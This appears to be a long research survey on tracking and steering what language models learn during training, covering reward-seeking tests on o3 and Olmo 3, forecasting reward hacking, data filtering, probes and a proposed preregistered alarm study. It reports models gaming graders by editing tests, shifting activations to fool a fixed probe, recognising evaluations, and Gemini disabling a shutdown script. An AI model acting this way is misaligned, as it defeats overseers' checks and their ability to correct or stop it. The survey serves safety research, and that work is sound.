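Reading the model's written reasoning would have shown the change less clearly. On tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, the two checkpoints mentioned their grader in 30 to 32% of transcripts and took actions aimed at the grader in 39 to 42%. These differences are small compared with the change in the promise test, though earlier work found that reasoning about graders became more common over the run.

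### The attempt to repeat it with Olmo 3

In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the same method on Olmo 3 during a course in AI safety research. Ai2 publishes checkpoints from before and after Olmo's RL stage, which uses rewards that a program can check, such as whether code passes its tests. vigji did not find the effect. The project's code, documents and test outputs are public, so other researchers can look for a reason.

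The two experiments differed in several ways that could matter:

| | o3 | Olmo 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints | Four from within one RL run | Before and after the RL stage |
| Model size | Not public | 32 billion weights at most |
| Earlier training | Not public in detail; the RL run had no safety training | Worked examples, then pairs of better and worse answers |
| How the model learned the documents | Full fine-tuning | Adapters (small trained additions) |

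The amount of RL may be the most important difference, though OpenAI has not published how much o3 received. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of Olmo 3* reports that Olmo 3.1, which had the same data as Olmo 3 at every stage but about three more weeks of RL, said about twice as often that it was being tested. This trait is different from reward-seeking, but the result shows that the length of the RL stage can affect a model's behavior.

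A lack of graded programming tasks does not explain the result. *Training Olmo 3 to Think and Code*, by a member of the Olmo team, describes an RL stage in which the model writes Python programs and earns reward when they pass test cases. Olmo can also cheat. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* tracks both reward hacking and broader misalignment over RL steps in a 7-billion-parameter Olmo that was first fine-tuned on synthetic documents.

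The method may instead have missed a real effect. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training procedure many times before they got reliable results, and they warn that a null result on a new model could just reflect a poor setup. A smaller model may also have a vaguer concept of a grader, in which case the documents would have little effect. To test the method, someone could train a copy of Olmo to please its grader and check whether the method detects it. Until then, the result is moderate evidence that RL does not always increase reward-seeking, and weaker evidence that Olmo has none.

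### Why a trait becomes more common

If RL makes one model a reward-seeker but not another, developers need to know what in the training caused the difference. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Apollo Research with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The researchers report that the framework held up in tests across several RL pipelines and models.

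Biologists have long had a similar tool, the Price equation, which shows how this kind of accounting works. In the form given by *The Replicator-Optimization Mechanism* (2026), it splits the change in a trait's average into two terms:

change = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E[w × Δz] / w̄

For a language model, z could be 1 if an answer contains reasoning about the grader and 0 if it doesn't. Then w is the answer's reward and w̄ is the average reward. The first term, selection, measures how much more reward answers with this reasoning get than answers without it. The second, transmission, measures how much of this reasoning is lost or gained as the model learns from those answers.

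Suppose 20% of answers contain reasoning about the grader. They earn 0.8 on average and the others earn 0.5, so the overall average is 0.56. In the simplest case, each kind of answer becomes more or less common in proportion to its reward:

- The covariance is 0.2 × 0.8 − 0.2 × 0.56 = 0.048. Dividing by 0.56 gives a selection term of 0.086, so the trait rises from 20% to 28.6%.
- If a tenth of the trait is lost in learning, the transmission term is 0.2 × 0.8 × (−0.1) / 0.56 = −0.029, and the trait rises only to 25.7%.

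Without the loss, the odds of the trait grow by a factor of 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6 in every round. A trait that starts at 20% passes 50% after three rounds and 96% after ten. It gains about 8.6 points in the first round, while a trait that starts at 1% gains only about 0.6. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* calls this pattern "rich-get-richer" and uses it to argue that a model's character before RL deserves attention.

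Real training takes smaller steps, and this arithmetic applies to only some RL algorithms. The equation also fits any change after the fact, so it can't predict a change by itself. Predicting one requires estimating how much the trait will increase reward later in training, when the model and its answers have changed.

The selection term also measures association, not cause. If careful answers earn more reward and also happen to mention the grader, the mentions would spread even if they contributed nothing to the reward. A developer who wanted to stop the mentions would need to know whether they contribute, because removing a loophole in the grader would help only if the model was using it.

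### More varied training

Van der Weij and colleagues, who developed the framework, also predict that for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies, including reward-seeking, that work across many environments. An environment is one type of task together with its grader.

A rough calculation shows why. Suppose a model can earn high reward either with a trick that works in only one environment or by working out what the grader wants, which works in all of them. At first, it uses the trick in 10% of answers and thinks about the grader in 0.1%. Each training update makes whichever strategy it reinforces 1% more common relative to ordinary answers. An update reinforces the trick only for its own environment, but reinforces thinking about the grader everywhere. The developer has 1,000 updates to divide equally:

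| Number of environments | Updates that reinforce each trick | Share of answers that think about the grader |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1% |
| 2 | 500 | 58% |
| 10 | 100 | 95% |
| 100 | 10 | 95% |

With a single environment, the trick keeps its head start. With ten, no trick gets enough practice to compete.

*Physics of RL*, an earlier paper on a toy model, reaches a similar conclusion. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more varied the training has to be for reward-seeking to take over. When initial rarity and training variety are both plotted on logarithmic scales, the boundary between where it takes over and where it doesn't is close to a straight line.

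Both calculations assume that a model that learns to think about the grader in one environment becomes more likely to do so in others. If the habit stays within programming tasks, adding other kinds of environments will have much less effect. The prediction, if correct, is a problem for developers, because varied training is also a standard way to stop models from learning narrow tricks. It might also explain the difference between o3 and Olmo 3, but outside researchers can't check this without knowing which environments OpenAI used.

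### Forecasting reward hacking

Reward hacking is easier to forecast than reward-seeking because researchers can usually recognise it in a model's answers. *SimHack* (2026) defines the onset of reward hacking as the first training step at which the model cheats in at least half of its answers. Researchers have to predict that step before they run the training.

*SimHack* shows that how often a starting model cheats isn't enough to predict how soon it will reach the halfway mark. Some models that cheated more at the start took substantially longer to get there, and the same starting model got there at very different times under different training recipes. Based on the selection arithmetic, one possible explanation is that the odds of cheating grow at different rates. If cheating starts at 5% and its odds grow by 10% a round, it takes about 31 rounds to reach half of all answers. It takes only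 about 10 rounds if it starts at 1% but its odds grow by 60% a round.

Abahana and others (2026) predicted reward hacking from diagnostics of the training run with an ROC-AUC of 0.82, which means that a randomly chosen case with hacking scores higher than a randomly chosen case without it 82% of the time. As with the grokking alarms, this figure doesn't show how many false alarms a lab would get.

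Suppose the scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width. To catch 80% of the runs that lead to hacking, the lab would also have to flag about 33% of the harmless runs. If one run in ten leads to hacking, the lab would correctly flag 8 out of 100 runs and wrongly flag 29. Catching 95% would mean flagging about 64% of the harmless runs. Such a predictor could help a lab decide which runs to inspect first, but a flag would be a poor reason to stop a run.

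Højmark and colleagues suggest that their measurement might also give early warning, since a sudden rise in the gap could mean that the grader has started to reward something the developer didn't intend. They have not tested this during a training run.

### What looking inside the model would have to add

This research all studies training dynamics and clearly concerns safety, but most of it is not interpretability. Højmark and colleagues change a model's weights to give it a belief, but then count comprehensions and broken promises. *SimHack* counts answers that cheat, and Abahana and others use diagnostics of the training run. Funders of interpretability can't take these results as evidence that it works, because the results show how much researchers can learn without it.

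Internal measurements could still help, possibly by requiring less fine-tuning. The full o3 comparison needed 36 fine-tuned copies per checkpoint, and even the smallest version needs two, whereas a good internal signal might need only the checkpoint itself. It might also work on future models that recognise the implanted beliefs as false and hide their reaction.

More importantly, it might distinguish motives that lead to the same behaviour. A model may seek approval for its own sake, or only to avoid being retrained before it can pursue something else. Højmark and colleagues' definition deliberately covers both. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that reward-seeking is one of several motives that training could favour about equally. A small gap between grader and developer would not rule out the others.

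The closest evidence comes from Anthropic, which measured its own models' activations during RL. As Højmark and colleagues summarise the results, a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8 found signs that the model was aware of a grader in around 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model never wrote about it. For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic used linear probes (simple classifiers fitted to activations) and found that the model represented environments differently depending on whether they were easy or hard to cheat in. Both this difference and unwritten reasoning about graders grew over training. When Anthropic steered the model away from its representation of the grader, it behaved differently and earned less reward.

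Unlike the behavioural studies, these results show an internal representation growing during RL and affecting what the model does. The fall in reward suggests that the model had been using the representation to score well. But steering can also lower reward by damaging the model in general, so the result would be stronger if steering by the same amount in random directions left the reward unchanged. Growth during training is only retrospective evidence. To pass a prospective test, this signal would have to predict cheating in new runs better than a count of suspicious answers does.

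In *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, Sun, Conmy and Engels made that kind of forecast for an earlier training stage, in which Olmo 3 learns from pairs of better and worse answers. They measured how the model's activations differed between the two answers in each pair and compared those differences with directions for particular values, much as others do with persona vectors. Their predictions, made without training the model, had a rank correlation of 0.741 with the actual changes in its values (a perfect ranking would give 1).

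Researchers can't apply the same method directly to RL, because the training answers don't exist until the model writes them. They could have the starting model write some answers, score them with the grader, and measure which internal traits correlate with high reward. This measurement would estimate the selection term for the first few updates. The estimate would become less reliable as the model changed, so they would probably have to repeat the measurement at later checkpoints.

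## Checking whether the knowledge improves a training decision

Knowing what a model is learning makes the model safer only if someone uses that knowledge to train it differently, stop the run or keep a different checkpoint. The result also has to be better than a simpler method would have given. Few studies go this far, and most end once the researchers have found or forecast a change.

### The intervention loop

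Barez and colleagues describe how a developer could act on such knowledge while a model is still training:

1. Monitor a quantity at each checkpoint, such as a score for one ability or a progress measure.
2. Decide in advance what range is acceptable and what to do if the model leaves it.
3. Intervene when it does, for example by changing the data, adding a penalty, or going back to an earlier checkpoint and resuming under new conditions.
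4. Re-evaluate the model, to check that the unwanted ability has gone and does not return as training continues.

The second step stops a developer from explaining away a bad reading once an expensive run is under way. The fourth step has to include further training because, in the BERT experiments, the suppressed structure came back more strongly after a brief penalty. A test just before the penalty ended would have been falsely reassuring.

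In their November 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues report that no published system runs the whole loop at scale, and none seems to have appeared since. They do say that work on persona vectors provides every step for fine-tuning.

To set the alarm threshold for their misalignment monitor, Nghiem and colleagues fitted it on two random seeds, predicted the third, and rotated the seeds. They scored each candidate threshold with a measure that weights precision (the share of alarms that are real) twice as heavily as recall (the share of dangerous checkpoints caught). A threshold of 5% misaligned answers scored 93.6% and one of 6% scored 93.4%, but they chose 6% because it had a lower miss rate. The threshold also defines which checkpoints count as dangerous, so the miss rate may be lower partly because borderline cases are no longer counted. A lab that fears missed dangers more than false alarms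 would want to weight recall more heavily.

Even a sensible signal may not improve the decision. *Improving Signals, Declining Encoder* (2026) tested this in networks that learn without labelled examples and sometimes get worse late in training. The researchers knew what information each network should contain, so they could score how readable that information was. Even the best combinations of signal and alarm rule, chosen in hindsight, gave an alarm within ten epochs in only 9 of 26 declines, and also gave alarms in some runs without a decline. The researchers then used each signal to choose a checkpoint to keep. The training loss and two standard quality measures kept improving while the network declined, so they nearly always selected a checkpoint from after the damage had begun. The median drop in readability was 0.21, the same as from keeping the final checkpoint without looking at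 any signal.

Software for changing a training run in progress is further along. *Interactive Training 2* (2026) lets people or automated controllers request changes to a live run, restricts what they may change and when, and records each decision and its outcome. Its developers warn that these restrictions cannot guarantee a safe choice, and that high-stakes use needs human approval and a plan for undoing changes.

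### Four interventions

The simplest intervention is to change the training data. Barez and colleagues describe work by O'Brien and others (2026), who removed documents likely to teach biohazardous knowledge from a pretraining corpus and then trained models with 6.9 billion weights on the rest. The models did not acquire the knowledge, and it was difficult to bring the ability out through adversarial fine-tuning. This is an advantage over unlearning, which may only hide knowledge that is still in the model. However, a developer has to choose the filter before pretraining and can test a different one only by pretraining again. The method required a description of the dangerous subject but very little knowledge of how a network stores it.

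A document filter must keep or discard each document whole. If a long history of medicine contains one paragraph on growing a pathogen, the developer must either discard the whole history or train the model on that paragraph. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead. They used sparse autoencoders to label tokens, then trained classifiers that need little compute on those labels, which did not have to be perfect. Compared with document filtering, token filtering achieved the same reduction in the unwanted ability with less loss of the abilities developers wanted to keep. This advantage grew with model size over a hundredfold range, and the filtered models could still go through safety training.

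Rathi and Radford call pretraining filters "a blunt instrument". Their classifier finds tokens related to a dangerous subject, which are not always the ones that teach the dangerous skill. Interpretability contributed the labels, so its value depends on how they compare with labels from a language model that only reads the text.

Gradient routing, which Cloud and others introduced in 2024, controls where in the network a model learns something. In its simplest form, it adds a mask m to the usual training step:

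new weights = θ − η × m × ∇L(θ)

The mask is 1 for weights that may learn from the current example and 0 for the others. A developer could, for instance, reserve a small part of the network for virology, let text labelled as virology update only that part, and switch it off after training. The routing makes this removal cleaner, but it does not make a model safer by itself. Nobody has to find the virology circuit, because the developer has decided in advance where it will form.

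The order of the data can have a similar effect. Bruijns and others (2026) found that training a model on one task before another produced separable circuits for the two tasks, so refusal training could target one of them more precisely.

Preventative steering changes a model's activations during fine-tuning. In the earlier persona vector example, bad training data raised a model's projection from 2.2 to 5.0. If the developer adds 2.8 along the vector throughout training, the activations are already where the data would push them, so training should change the weights less. When the developer removes the addition after training, the projection ideally returns to 2.2. If the developer adds only 2, the weights may change to supply the other 0.8. Adding 4 could push the weights in the opposite direction. Runjin Chen and others found that preventative steering limited how much of a trait models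 acquired.

| Intervention | What it changes | Main cost or limit | What it owes to knowledge of internal structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | Which documents the model reads | Harmless material goes too, and a new filter needs a new pretraining run | Very little |
| Token filtering | Which tokens the model learns from | Needs token labels, and removes related knowledge as well as the dangerous skill | Some, for the labels |
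| Gradient routing | Which weights learn from which examples | Needs labels in advance and a second step to remove the ability | Some, since it relies on how training places a mechanism |
| Preventative steering | Activations during fine-tuning | Covers only traits with a known vector | A great deal |

None of these methods requires a measurement showing that a mechanism is forming. Token filtering and preventative steering use tools developed on finished models. Gradient routing draws more on research on training, and Barez and colleagues trace the idea to the smeared keys that let induction heads form in a single layer.

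### Side effects

Changing the training data can alter what a model does with the data that remains. In one case, deleting some people's details made a model memorise more of other people's. A developer who tested only for the deleted details would have judged the deletion a success and missed this increase.

Filtering by subject can also miss data that spreads a trait. In subliminal learning (Cloud and others), a student model picks up a teacher model's hidden bias from seemingly unrelated data, such as sequences of numbers. Schrodi and others (2026) found that the transfer depends on the network's early layers, and that a small set of "divergence tokens" carries the trait. These are the tokens at which teachers with different biases would write something different. Searching for text about the bias would not find them, so studying how the trait spreads could tell a developer what to remove.

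### Choosing which data to change

Goodfire's work on Olmo's preference data, which showed that training had weakened the model's refusals, comes closest to a complete loop. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* (June 2026) describes the method, in which researchers pass the preferred and rejected answers through the model before training on them and look for internal concepts that are more active in one group than in the other. *Where Do LLM Values Come From* identifies these concepts as labelled sparse autoencoder features. Training should strengthen the concepts that are more active in the preferred answers.

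Goodfire reports that these forecasts explained 90% of the variation in what models learned (R² = 0.9). It tested the method on models with 8 to 70 billion parameters, mostly using Olmo's 260,000 preference pairs. After it changed the data or the training, models still improved by a similar amount in general performance but did not become more willing to answer harmful requests.

Two other problems were harder to fix. Preference training had taught models to offer more web links on sensitive topics, and almost all of the links were invented. Goodfire's changes only partly reduced this. Training had also taught models to flatter people who asked grand but meaningless questions about physics, and Goodfire could not fully remove the flattery either. An ordinary behavioural test of flattery had shown almost no overall change, so the forecast identified a problem that the test had missed.

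Goodfire tested the method by adding mentions of goblins to some of the training answers until the model mentioned them in about half of its responses, then finding and removing the cause. This confirms that the method works on a known fault, but a search for the word "goblin" would also have found it. The physics result is better evidence because nobody planted it. Goodfire sells the platform that does this analysis, which is a reason to want independent replications.

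Goodfire also makes its changes before training. It forecasts the effect of a dataset, changes the data or the training procedure, and tests the result. It does not monitor a run and intervene when a measurement leaves a fixed range, but it plans to offer live views of training later.

In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee fine-tuned Olmo 3 7B on about 25,000 documents and picked seven behaviours of the resulting model, such as using bold text, presenting both sides of a question and refusing harmful requests. For each behaviour, they ranked the documents by how much each seemed to contribute to it, using probes, activations, gradients and a language model that read the text. They then removed the top 10% or 25% and trained again. For every behaviour except refusal, this generally worked no better than removing documents at random.

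Removing every bold marker from the training data did not make the model use bold less often. Training on coding problems alone still brought out most of the behaviours, though not refusal. Rosser and Lee suspect that the model had already learned a general assistant character during midtraining, and that almost any fine-tuning on chat data brings the whole character out. If so, no small set of documents is responsible for these behaviours. They used a shortened version of Olmo's fine-tuning, on 1% of the data, so full fine-tuning might give different results.

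They also ran a test in which they knew the right answer. They mixed 6,000 examples of reckless financial advice, which cause emergent misalignment, with 6,000 harmless ones, and used each method to choose 6,000 to remove:

| How they chose what to remove | Share of the bad examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | – | 18.7% |
| At random | 50% | 13.9% |
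| Gradients | 71% | 12.2% |
| Activations | 68% | 6.1% |
| Probe | 76% | 2.7% |
| Language model reading the text | 97% | 0% |
| True labels | 100% | 0% |

Each figure in the last column comes from 800 answers, so the gap between gradients and random removal could be due to chance. The probe did much better than either, but a language model that read the documents without using the trained model's internals did best.

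Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* reports the opposite ranking. Preference training had made OLMo 2 7B comply with harmful requests that it previously refused. Removing the training examples that a probe flagged reduced this compliance by 63%. A language-model judge and a gradient method achieved smaller reductions and cost ten times as much, not counting the cost of training the probe. Swapping the preferred and rejected labels on the probe-flagged examples, instead of removing them, reduced compliance by 78%.

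The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to, because the harmful behaviour Goodfire studied was a loss of refusal, the one behaviour that Rosser and Lee could also filter. They found that probes and the language model worked best for refusal, and that probes needed much less compute. Reckless financial advice is easy to recognise by reading it, which favours the language model. So far, the best-supported advantages of looking inside the model are that it takes less compute and that it finds changes nobody had thought to test for.

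### When training targets the signal

A measurement can become unreliable if developers train a model to score well on it, which is an example of Goodhart's law. A network can learn to score well on a probe either by changing its behaviour or by changing only the activations that the probe reads.

Suppose a layer outputs two numbers per token, (3, 3) for harmful answers and (0, 0) for harmless ones. The probe adds the two numbers and subtracts 3, so harmful answers score 3 and harmless ones −3. Training to lower the score might teach the model to stop writing harmful answers. But it might only change the second number, so that harmful answers produce (3, −3) and score −3, the same as harmless ones. If the later layers use only the first number, the model is as harmful as before. A new probe fitted to the changed model could subtract the second number, and harmful answers would again score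 3.

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) compared training against fixed and refitted probes in models with 7 to 14 billion weights. Models trained against a fixed probe quickly shifted their activations to what the probe classified as safe, but kept the bad behaviour. When the researchers refitted the probe after every training step, models became less likely to help with harmful requests, or more honest, and kept most of their general ability. A fresh probe could still detect harmfulness or dishonesty about as well as in the original models.

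This is good evidence that training on internal signals does not always make them useless to the people who rely on them. But the researchers refitted the probe using examples they had already labelled as harmful or dishonest, which they could not have done for a problem they did not know about. The models' harmless behaviour was also not quite what a developer would want, because they rarely refused. When asked for a bomb-making tutorial, one model took "bomb" to mean delicious food and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas.

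Developers can weaken a monitor's signal without training on it directly, by discarding models until one passes the monitor. Suppose the monitor misses a fifth of harmful models and never flags a harmless one. If one candidate model in ten is harmful, only about 2% of those that pass will be harmful. If nine in ten are harmful, 64% of those that pass will be, because the harmful models the monitor misses now outnumber the harmless ones. The same problem can arise when a developer uses the same persona vector to screen training data and to judge the resulting model. Screening removes the examples the vector detects, so any trait that gets through is more likely to be one the vector doesn't detect.

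Some people in AI safety call using interpretability in training "the most forbidden technique" because they want at least one way of inspecting a model to remain unaffected by training. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind disagreed in February 2026, in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*. He does not know whether using interpretability to train the most capable models would be good overall, but he thinks it could help a great deal and that skipping the research that could settle the question would be a mistake.

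### The case for pragmatic interpretability

Researchers disagree about whether interpretability has to beat simpler methods. Nanda's team decided that it usually should. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which explains why they gave up trying to reverse-engineer whole networks, they say that researchers easily fool themselves about their progress. They recommend choosing a real goal, then a "proxy task" on today's models that gives objective feedback and where success would count as progress towards that goal. They also recommend "method minimalism", which means starting with simple methods, such as prompting or reading a model's written reasoning, and developing complex ones only after those fail.

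The main example is an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had shown no misalignment on Anthropic's existing tests. The model had become better at recognising tests and behaving well in them. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction for awareness of being tested from the model's activations, the measured rate of misalignment rose to about 8%. In a talk summarised in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda noted that this simple steering worked better than more complex methods.

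The team reached its view partly because its own work on sparse autoencoders was disappointing. It spent much of 2024 on them and improved how accurately they reconstructed activations, but could not tell how useful that accuracy was. Tests on actual tasks were more informative. For example, the team had expected classifiers built from autoencoder features to work better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not.

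Another case needed no interpretability tools. Gemini sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished its work, which looked like resistance to being turned off. The researchers read its reasoning, which showed confusion about which instruction took priority. When the instructions clearly put shutdown first, Gemini always complied.

Much of the research on training dynamics would have difficulty meeting these standards. The team does not consider toy models or very small language models generally useful settings, and says that projects using them need an especially convincing goal and proxy task. But a proxy task can be a prediction that tests understanding of a phenomenon, so successfully forecasting a transition would qualify. The team also says it would welcome a complicated method from singular learning theory if it demonstrably worked.

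Defenders of basic science reply that the most valuable discoveries are hard to plan. One commenter on the article asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict, before inventing their theories, how those theories would change the world. Another answered that the vast majority of progress comes from modest improvements. The team concedes that undirected research may produce the biggest breakthroughs, and wants some of the field to pursue it. But it thinks too many researchers already do, because they enjoy it, and advises them to check every couple of weeks whether an idea is leading anywhere.

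*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects to comparing interpretability directly with baselines. It argues that interpretability has overhead that behaviour-based methods do not, so direct comparisons lead researchers to keep work that improves a score and discard work that produces understanding. Biderman and colleagues likewise treat the ability to predict, redirect and design training as a sign of understanding, not as the goal. They point out that someone could find a working training recipe by trying thousands and still not know why it works.

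*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* offers a new reason for optimism about the ambitious programme that Nanda's team left. Cammarata argues that researchers misread early evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons. Almost no neurons in the last layer of an old image classifier made sense, but 99 to 100% did after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with no change in size or training data. Cammarata presents this interpretation as a working hypothesis. If it holds for large language models, following a mechanism through training would be much easier, though someone would still have to show that doing so leads to better decisions.

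The two sides are partly answering different questions. A funder can reasonably support a project that does not yet beat any baseline if it might produce understanding that is useful later. But a claim that the research already makes models safer needs a comparison with a baseline.

### What developers do now

Developers have publicly described more monitoring and auditing than changes to training. Anthropic has used interpretability to audit models before release and to look for signs that models think about their graders during reinforcement learning. It is less clear how often the results have led Anthropic to change a training run.

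Goodfire makes the most direct claims about training. In *Our Series B*, a funding announcement, it says it halved a language model's hallucinations with training informed by interpretability. Ai2 quotes a Goodfire researcher who says the team could change one part of Olmo's training and compare the result with the official checkpoints, instead of guessing which part was responsible.

The link with OpenAI is looser. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that OpenAI's leaders, including Sam Altman, spoke with Goodfire several times in the summer of 2026. At the time, OpenAI's staff were trying to understand how its AI had caused security breaches inside and outside the company. The report shows that OpenAI was seriously interested in Goodfire's technology, but not that OpenAI has used it to train a model. Barez and colleagues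 give another example of how little outsiders can see, noting that OpenAI has not fully explained how it made its gpt-oss models much harder to fine-tune than comparable open models.

The engineering work may also hold developers back. In the discussion of his February post, Nanda wrote that the leading labs would have to rework highly optimised training systems to use a model's internals, and that he would be very surprised if they did so soon. A commenter asked why labs could not just use the internals in the later stages of training. The experiments with refitted probes did this on small open models by training an adapter and leaving the original weights unchanged.

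## Designing a study that would show a link to safety

Researchers have mostly tested the links between an internal measurement and a safer model one at a time. A single study could test them together, and most of it could use models small enough for a university.

### Predict, intervene, design

Biderman and colleagues propose judging progress by three abilities, each harder than the one before. Prediction means forecasting a property of a model from its training set-up before the run ends, and ideally before it starts. Intervention means recognising that a run is likely to end badly and redirecting it in time. Design means choosing the properties first, then building a training procedure that reliably produces them.

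Anyone who understood training well could do all of these, so a research programme that can do none of them has little basis for claiming to understand it. But people can acquire each ability without understanding training. For example, labs forecast a large run's final loss using curves that don't explain what the model is learning. A lab could intervene successfully by cutting the learning rate at every alarm, because a model that learns less of everything also learns less of the unwanted behaviour. A lab could also find a working recipe by trial and error.

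The difference matters for safety because a method that nobody can explain may fail without warning when conditions change. Biderman and colleagues suggest a stricter test for interpretations: researchers who have found a real mechanism should be able to predict what a model will do after a change that keeps the mechanism but breaks the shortcuts that could be mistaken for it. Success on a different kind of model is therefore stronger evidence than another success on the same kind.

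### A trait and a signal

A good trait for the study is reward hacking on programming tasks, where a model cheats by editing the tests or by writing a program that prints the expected answers. A loophole in the grader is enough to produce this behavior, so researchers don't have to plant it in the training data. They can detect it reliably by running each program against a second, hidden set of tests. To check that the trait matters outside programming puzzles, they should also record how often the model tells a user that a program works when it doesn't.

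The signal could be how strongly the model represents its grader while working on a task. This is a reasonable candidate because Anthropic has found that such a representation grows during RL and affects behaviour. Researchers would fit a linear probe to the starting model, run every checkpoint on the same 200 tasks, none of which would mention grading, and record how far the average probe score has moved from its starting value.

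The researchers would develop the signal on about 40 training runs of a model with around 8 billion weights, half of them with a loophole in the grader. At this stage they could try any layer, threshold or set of tasks. Success on these runs would not be evidence that the signal works, because the researchers chose it to fit them.

### What to fix in writing

Before the test runs start, the researchers publish a dated plan and freeze their code. If each run has 1,000 training steps and a checkpoint every 20, the plan might contain:

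| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Event | The first of two checkpoints in a row at which the model cheats on at least 5% of 1,000 tasks |
| Alarm | The signal moves more than three standard deviations beyond its usual range in harmless runs, at two checkpoints in a row |
| Lead time | The alarm comes 60 to 400 steps before the event |
| Exclusions | Only runs that crash before step 200 |
| Passing score | At most six misses and six false alarms in each test set |

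The minimum lead of 60 steps gives someone three checkpoints to confirm an alarm and prepare a response. Without a minimum, a late alarm could count as a warning. When Wang and colleagues compared versions of their grokking alarm, the best one went off in all four runs that grokked, but in two of them only after grokking had begun. The maximum lead excludes alarms that go off near the start of every run.

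The plan should include the rules for excluding runs, because exclusions can change the result. Wang and colleagues left out runs that generalised too early to count as grokking. That rule is sensible, but a researcher who adopted a similar one after seeing the alarms could use it to remove inconvenient runs.

The threshold should be code that returns yes or no. METR, an evaluation group, agreed with Anthropic in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. A threshold is a poor trigger for action if two well-informed parties can disagree about whether a model has crossed it.

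### Runs that nobody has seen

The researchers then test the frozen alarm on three sets of runs. The first uses the same model with new random seeds and programming environments, the second a model about four times larger from the same family, and the third a model from a different family. On the new models, they may recalibrate the signal with a few harmless runs, following a rule already in the plan, but they may not adjust it after seeing any cheating.

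In half the runs of each set, the trait should never appear, but the conditions should make false alarms likely. Some of these runs should have no loophole but constantly mention tests and graders, to catch a probe that detects only the topic. In others, the learning rate should change halfway through, because that changes many internal measurements. A few should contain a loophole that the model doesn't find.

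A behavioural monitor with the same budget as the probe watches the same runs. That budget has to include the runs and researcher time used to develop the probe. The monitor will be a hard baseline to beat, because the model writes thousands of answers during RL anyway and the monitor only has to check some of them. If it checks 100 answers per checkpoint, its sample has an 87% chance of including at least one cheat when the model cheats in 2% of answers, but only about a 10% chance when the rate is 0.1%.

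The researchers should also score a predictor that needs almost no computation because it uses only the training settings and the average timing in the development runs. Weight decay alone predicted a lot about grokking, and batch size and passage length predicted when induction heads would form.

Because the researchers apply all the monitors to the same runs, they can concentrate on the runs where the monitors disagree. Suppose the internal alarm catches nine cases that the behavioural monitor misses, and the behavioural monitor catches one that the internal alarm misses. If the two were equally good, a split at least that uneven would happen about 2% of the time.

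### How many runs

If an alarm catches a proportion p of events, the chance that it catches all of n independent events is pⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for p gives the lowest hit rate that a perfect record supports at 95% one-sided confidence:

p = 0.05^(1/n)

For three successes in three runs this is about 37%. An alarm that misses nearly two-thirds of events would still produce that record one time in 20. The same reasoning, with a longer formula, covers records that include misses:

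| Record | Hit rate it supports |
|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 37% |
| 4 of 5 (the grokking alarm) | 34% |
| 10 of 10 | 74% |
| 20 of 24 (Nghiem and colleagues' misalignment monitor) | 66% |
| 54 of 60 | 81% |
| 59 of 59 | 95% |

The last row shows the least evidence that could establish a hit rate of 95%, but it would make a bad plan. An alarm whose true hit rate was exactly 95% would catch all 59 events only about 5% of the time. An alarm would need a true hit rate of 99.6% to have an 80% chance of passing.

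A more practical aim is to show that the alarm catches more than 80% of events and goes off in fewer than 20% of harmless runs. With 30 runs of each kind in each set, the plan could allow two misses and two false alarms. An alarm with a true hit rate of 95% would then meet the first requirement 81% of the time. But the alarm has to meet both requirements in each of three sets, and one that was right 95% of the time on both kinds of run would pass all six tests only 29% of the time. With 60 runs of each kind in each set, or 360 in total, and six errors of each kind allowed, it would pass all six 83% of the time.

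These figures assume that the runs are independent, and runs that share an environment are not. If each group of m runs shares an environment, and the outcomes within a group have a correlation of ρ, then n runs carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 60 runs spread over ten environments, six seeds in each and a correlation of 0.5, that is 60 / 3.5, or about 17. Sixty hits out of 60 would then support a hit rate of only about 84%. The researchers should therefore use as many environments as they can, with one or two seeds in each. The same caution applies to the 20 of 24 in the table, because those runs used only four models and two harmful datasets.

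### Acting on the alarm

So far the researchers have only observed training runs, because changing a run would stop them from seeing whether the alarm was right. They need new runs to test the decision to intervene. Each time an alarm goes off in one of these runs, they choose at random whether to intervene or let training continue. If they used their own judgment instead, they might intervene mostly in runs that looked easy to fix.

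The intervention should be something a lab would realistically do. For example, staff could go back to a checkpoint from before the signal rose, spend a fixed number of hours looking for loopholes in the environments, close any they find and resume training. They should not train the model to lower its probe score, since it might learn to cheat in ways the probe doesn't detect.

Every run then continues to its planned end. The researchers measure cheating on the hidden tests, false claims to users, cheating on kinds of task not included in training, and general ability. They also have to measure ability in harmless runs that had a false alarm, because an unnecessary intervention can reduce it.

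If 90% of alarmed runs end in cheating when nobody intervenes and 50% do when someone does, about 20 runs in each group give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. This would show only that intervening beats doing nothing. A lab has other options:

- intervene when the behavioural monitor raises an alarm
- inspect the environments at a fixed step in every run, with no monitor at all
- let training finish and repair the model afterwards

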